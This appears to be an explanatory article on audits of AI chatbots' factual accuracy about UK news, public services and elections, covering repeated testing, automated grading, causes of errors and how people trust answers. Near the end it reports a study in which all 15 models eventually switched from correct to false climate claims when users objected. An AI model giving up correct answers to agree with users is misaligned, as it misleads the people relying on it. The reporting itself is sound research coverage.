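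TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the audit, names the chatbots as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek and gives examples of their answers. One question was when England last won a major football trophy. The correct answer is 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but several chatbots answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

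### What a single test would miss

Suppose one chatbot always gets the same fifth of the questions wrong, and another has a one-in-five chance of getting each question wrong. Both would score about 80% on a single test. The difference matters to users because asking again would often expose the second chatbot's errors but never the first's.

Repetition also catches occasional errors. If a chatbot gets a question wrong one day in ten, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the problem. If the days are independent, the chance of missing it for 70 days in a row is

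0.9⁷⁰ ≈ 0.0006

A long-running test is most informative when the right answer changes. In June, a chatbot that named Starmer as prime minister would have been marked correct whether it had read that morning's news or was repeating its training text. Once Burnham took office in July, only a chatbot with newer information was likely to be right. DeepSeek's answer in September evidently didn't depend on who was prime minister that day, so its earlier correct answers may not have either.

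Seventy answers to one question still concern only one fact, and 22 questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots are wrong in general. A changed answer also isn't necessarily a guess, because the software may have picked different words, the search program may have returned different pages, or the developer may have updated the model. Answers that change when the question is reworded on the same day would be better evidence of guessing, and Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* includes such changes in its definition of consistency.

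Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, used new questions instead. Over 14 days in February 2026, they tested six chatbots on 2,100 factual questions taken from BBC stories published the same day. This tests whether a chatbot can find a fact only hours old, but not whether its answer would stay the same on a later day.

### Questions about public services and elections

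Full Fact's questions were at least partly about simple facts. Two other audits from 2026 were much larger but moved further from them.

Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, tested 11 models for the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British research organisation, on 22,066 questions about government services, such as how to apply for Universal Credit, the main UK welfare payment. A language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, wrote the questions and expected answers from 2,781 pages of the government's website, gov.uk. The model wrote each question in the style of people who ask for advice on Reddit, and for an invented person of a certain age, education and region. Three people checked a sample of 100.

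Most of the questions ask how to do something, and the expected answers average about 500 characters. Another language model graded the responses using an adapted version of FActScore, a method for checking a response against reference texts. The grades measure agreement with gov.uk, so a response may lose marks for a true statement that the page leaves out. Majithia and colleagues point out that the expected answers will also go out of date as policies change. A model with newer information could then lose marks for a correct answer.

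The Open Data Institute (ODI) reported that the models were generally accurate, but that some answers were badly wrong and quality varied greatly for every model. The models seldom declined to answer. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* adds that quality varied most for specialised or less common questions, which fits the evidence that models recall rare facts less reliably. In one of the ODI's examples, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly stated that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. All the wrong answers the ODI quotes came from open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about ChatGPT or Gemini.

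Forum AI, an American startup, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, 90% of the answers about elections failed on at least one of accuracy, bias and choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained a factual error.

Even 36% is hard to compare with an error rate on simple questions, because a long answer can go wrong in many places. If an answer makes 15 claims and each has a 3% chance of being false (invented figures), the chance of at least one error is

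1 − 0.97¹⁵ = 0.37

A model with the same accuracy would get only 3% of one-claim answers wrong. Forum AI reports, as one of its "sharpest findings", that the most professional-looking answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain errors. Length might also explain part of this, because those answers may have made more claims.

| Audit | Questions | Who graded | Main result |
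|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fact | 22, repeated daily, from simple facts to contested civic topics | Full Fact's staff, by hand | Many accurate answers, with recurring outdated and incomplete ones |
| Majithia and colleagues (ODI) | 22,066, mostly about procedures | A language model, using answers based on gov.uk | Generally accurate, but very uneven |
| Forum AI | Over 3,100, about politics, health and world affairs | Forum AI's own model, built with advice from experts | Factual errors in nearly 36% of election answers |

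Trust in the two automatic graders should depend on how often they agree with people. Fan and colleagues measured this agreement rate for the judge in HalluHard. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters had people grade four chatbots' answers about the news and concluded that the chatbots routinely misrepresent it.

The same chatbot can also rank very differently in different audits. Grok was the worst of the four chatbots in Forum AI's audit, with a factual error in nearly 52% of its election answers, but the best of five in a British study published the same month. For that study, the think tank Demos asked free chatbots 75 questions about three constituencies before the Scottish Parliament election of May 2026, as Arab48's *روبوتات الذكاء الاصطناعي نشرت معلومات مضللة خلال الانتخابات الاسكتلندية* (2026) reports. Grok gave wrong information 9% of the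 time, compared with 22% for Gemini and 46% for ChatGPT. The two audits used different questions, countries and definitions of an error, so neither ranking is a reliable guide for someone with a different kind of question.

### Errors and their causes

These audits record what a chatbot got wrong, but rarely why. DeepSeek may have named Starmer from memory without searching, or its search program may have found an old page. DeepSeek may also have received a current page and kept its memorised answer, as models sometimes do in experiments where the text they are given contradicts what they memorised. The user would read the same name in each case.

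Now and then the answer itself gives the cause away. TRT Haber describes a question about how many migrants reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. Most models gave correct figures, but on 4 August Gemini said 12,210. Full Fact's checkers worked out where this number came from:

14,526 − 2,316 = 12,210

The first figure is the total for the year through 1 August, and the second is the number of arrivals in July. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes the people who arrived on 1 August. Gemini is very unlikely to have stored a total that was only three days old, so it almost certainly took both figures from pages it had found. The error came from combining them, so checking only the sources would have missed it.

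Three of the audits also found chatbots applying rules to places or elections they don't cover. Full Fact found chatbots applying the rules of one part of the UK to the whole country. In the ODI's tests, Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available. In the Demos study, chatbots claimed that people in Scotland needed ID to vote at polling stations, which is true for UK general elections but not for Scottish Parliament elections.

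One possible cause is that the models give the most common rule and ignore where the user lives. A chatbot that did this would give the right answer to most people in England, and would look correct in an audit that included only English users. A model that answers "Sweden" for everyone called Lindgren would be similar. But the same errors could come from a search program that returned the English page, or from a model that had never stored the Scottish rule. We can't tell from the audits which explanation is right.

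When the Open Data Institute (ODI) made models answer more briefly, their accuracy fell. The ODI takes this as a sign that the models don't give gov.uk priority over other sources. That may be right, but Gekhman and colleagues found that a model recalls more facts when it writes more before answering, so a limit on length could lower accuracy whatever sources the model had learned from.

### How people judge an answer

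Wrong answers do more harm if people believe them. In a poll of 2,005 British adults that accompanied the Demos study, 20% of voters had used a chatbot or an AI search tool for information about elections. According to the second International AI Safety Report, cited by Computer Weekly, people follow bad advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or think the system's judgement is better than their own.

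Chatbots don't always give such signs. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, complains that they use the same confident tone whether an answer is current, outdated or about something that hasn't happened yet. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) tested how well people can judge models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions from the models' explanations. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read ordinary explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

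In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that people reported more trust in a commercial chatbot's answers when the answers had citations, even if the citations were random rather than relevant. The study compared answers with no citations, one or five. People who checked the citations reported less trust, though some of them may have checked because they already had doubts.

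In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) tested when 308 participants relied on a model's answers. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Participants relied less on wrong answers when these came with sources or with explanations that contradicted themselves.

So people seem able to use a contradiction when they see one. But each user probably asked the football question only once. Someone who was told 2022 on Sunday had no way of knowing that the same chatbot would answer 2025 on Monday.

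### When a chatbot and an official page disagree

Among other questions, Full Fact asked chatbots how much money asylum seekers receive to live on. According to TRT Haber, several gave a weekly rate of £8.86, although the rate had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the old rate as if it were current.

Suppose a volunteer who helps asylum seekers gets the answer £8.86 and then finds £9.95 on the government's website. The difference is £1.09 a week, or about £57 a year, which is a lot for someone living on this payment. The volunteer should first check whether both figures refer to the same rate. Both could be right if the benefit has one rate for people whose housing includes meals and another for people who buy their own food.

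If they do describe the same payment, the volunteer could ask again in different words, preferably in a new conversation and without mentioning £9.95. A third figure would suggest that the chatbot is guessing. If it switches to £9.95, the first answer was unreliable, but the switch doesn't show which figure is right. If it gives £8.86 again, it is less likely to be guessing, but the answer could still be out of date.

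Some invented figures make this clearer. Before looking at the official page, the volunteer thinks there is a 60% chance that the chatbot has the current rate, a 30% chance that it has an old one and a 10% chance that it is guessing. A chatbot with either rate repeats it 95% of the time when someone rewords the question, and a guessing one repeats its answer 20% of the time. After two rewordings with the same answer, the chance that the rate is old is

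0.3 × 0.95² / (0.6 × 0.95² + 0.3 × 0.95² + 0.1 × 0.2²) = 0.33

The chance of a guess has dropped from 10% to about 0.5%, but the current rate is still only twice as likely as the old one. An old fact that appears in many training texts, or on a page that the search program keeps finding, can produce the same answer indefinitely.

Telling the chatbot that it is wrong is a worse test. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* reports on a University College London study, commissioned by UNESCO, in which users repeatedly disputed correct answers about climate science. All 15 models eventually switched to wrong answers, and eight out of ten of these switches came at the first mild objection. If the volunteer objects and the chatbot changes its answer to £9.95, it may only be agreeing with the volunteer.

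Opening the page the chatbot cited is more useful. If the page gives no rate, it doesn't support £8.86. If it gives £9.95, the chatbot misread the page or didn't use it. If it gives £8.86, the volunteer still needs to look for a date.

The volunteer should check the date from which each rate applies, because a charity might have updated its page last week to correct a phone number and left the old rate in place. An official announcement from June 2025 can look old but still be right if the rate hasn't changed since. If the cited page gives £8.86 as the rate for 2024 and the government's page gives £9.95 from June 2025, the pages don't contradict each other, and the volunteer should use £9.95. If neither page has a date, the volunteer should ask the office that makes the payment.
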